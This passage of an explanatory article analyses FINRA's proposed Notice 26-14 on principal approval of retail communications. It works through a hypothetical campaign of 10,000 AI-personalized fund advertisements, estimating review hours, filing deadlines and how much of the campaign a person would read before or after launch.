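The projections rule, which the SEC approved in October, relies on firms' own procedures, much as Notice 26-14 would. According to Almazora, firms must adopt policies designed to match projections to the audience's likely finances and goals, explain the assumptions and risks, and keep records of where the figures came from. FINRA first suggested the idea in 2017. SEC staff approved a narrower version in July 2024, but the commission suspended that approval days later, and FINRA submitted a new version in February 2026. After receiving comments, FINRA dropped an explicit requirement that projections have a reasonable basis.

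Notice 26-14 is at a much earlier stage. FINRA's *Notices* listed no decision on it as of late October 2026, and FINRA would normally need the SEC's approval before changing the rule. The final version could therefore differ considerably from the proposal, and approval is still mandatory.

The SEC has accepted a similar argument about a different kind of approval. When an investment adviser places one large order for many clients, the broker must later divide the shares among their accounts, and some of these allocations needed a principal's approval. In September 2026 the SEC agreed to exempt all of them, and FINRA set 16 November as the effective date. FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026) describes the approval as having "limited utility" in an automated environment. But deciding whether an advertisement is misleading takes judgment, while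 an allocation can be checked against instructions.

### Which of the 10,000 advertisements would a person see?

If each of the fund's 10,000 advertisements reaches more than 25 retail investors, the current rule requires a principal to approve all of them before they run, which takes 333 hours.

Under the proposal, the broker-dealer could require advance approval of every advertisement for the fund. It would have good reasons to do so under the eight factors, since all 10,000 advertisements promote a product and the model tailors each one to an audience. FINRA proposed the change partly because AI produces so much material, but under its own factors, personalized AI advertising seems to need the most care.

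The firm might instead require approval only for advertisements that include performance figures. If there are 2,000 of these, the principal could read them in 67 hours. An advertisement that implies last year's return will recur would probably be among them. But one that leaves out the fees might contain no performance figures, and so would run unread with the other 8,000.

Under the proposal, FINRA would still require a principal to approve each communication before the firm files it, and firms would still have to file most advertisements for registered funds, such as mutual funds, within ten business days of first use. If the fund is registered, the principal would therefore have to approve the other 8,000 variants soon after launch, unless they qualified for an exclusion from filing, such as the one for templates.

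| Rule and circumstances | Approved before the advertisements run | Approved afterwards, before filing |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule | All 10,000 | None |
| Proposal, if the firm requires approval for every fund advertisement | All 10,000 | None |
| Proposal, if the firm requires approval only for performance figures | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The same, if the firm doesn't have to file the advertisements | 2,000 | None |

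For a registered fund, the proposal might not save the firm any reading time. The firm could launch sooner, but a team of four would then have to spend most of the next ten business days reading the remaining 8,000 advertisements. The principal could withdraw a misleading one, but investors might already have seen it. The firm could reduce the harm by having its AI judge screen all 10,000 first and having the principal read the doubtful ones before launch.

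FINRA's own review would come even later. In 2025 its staff took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after first use, so an advertisement filed on the last permitted day could run for five weeks before the firm heard from FINRA. If the firm filed all 10,000 variants separately, the campaign would add about 17% to the after-use filings FINRA now receives in a year, and the wait would probably grow.

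The proposal would most affect advertisements that firms don't have to file with FINRA, such as an established firm's general advertising for its brokerage service. A principal must currently approve these before they run. Under the proposal, if the firm's procedures classed them as low-risk, they could run without anyone at the firm or at FINRA ever reading them.
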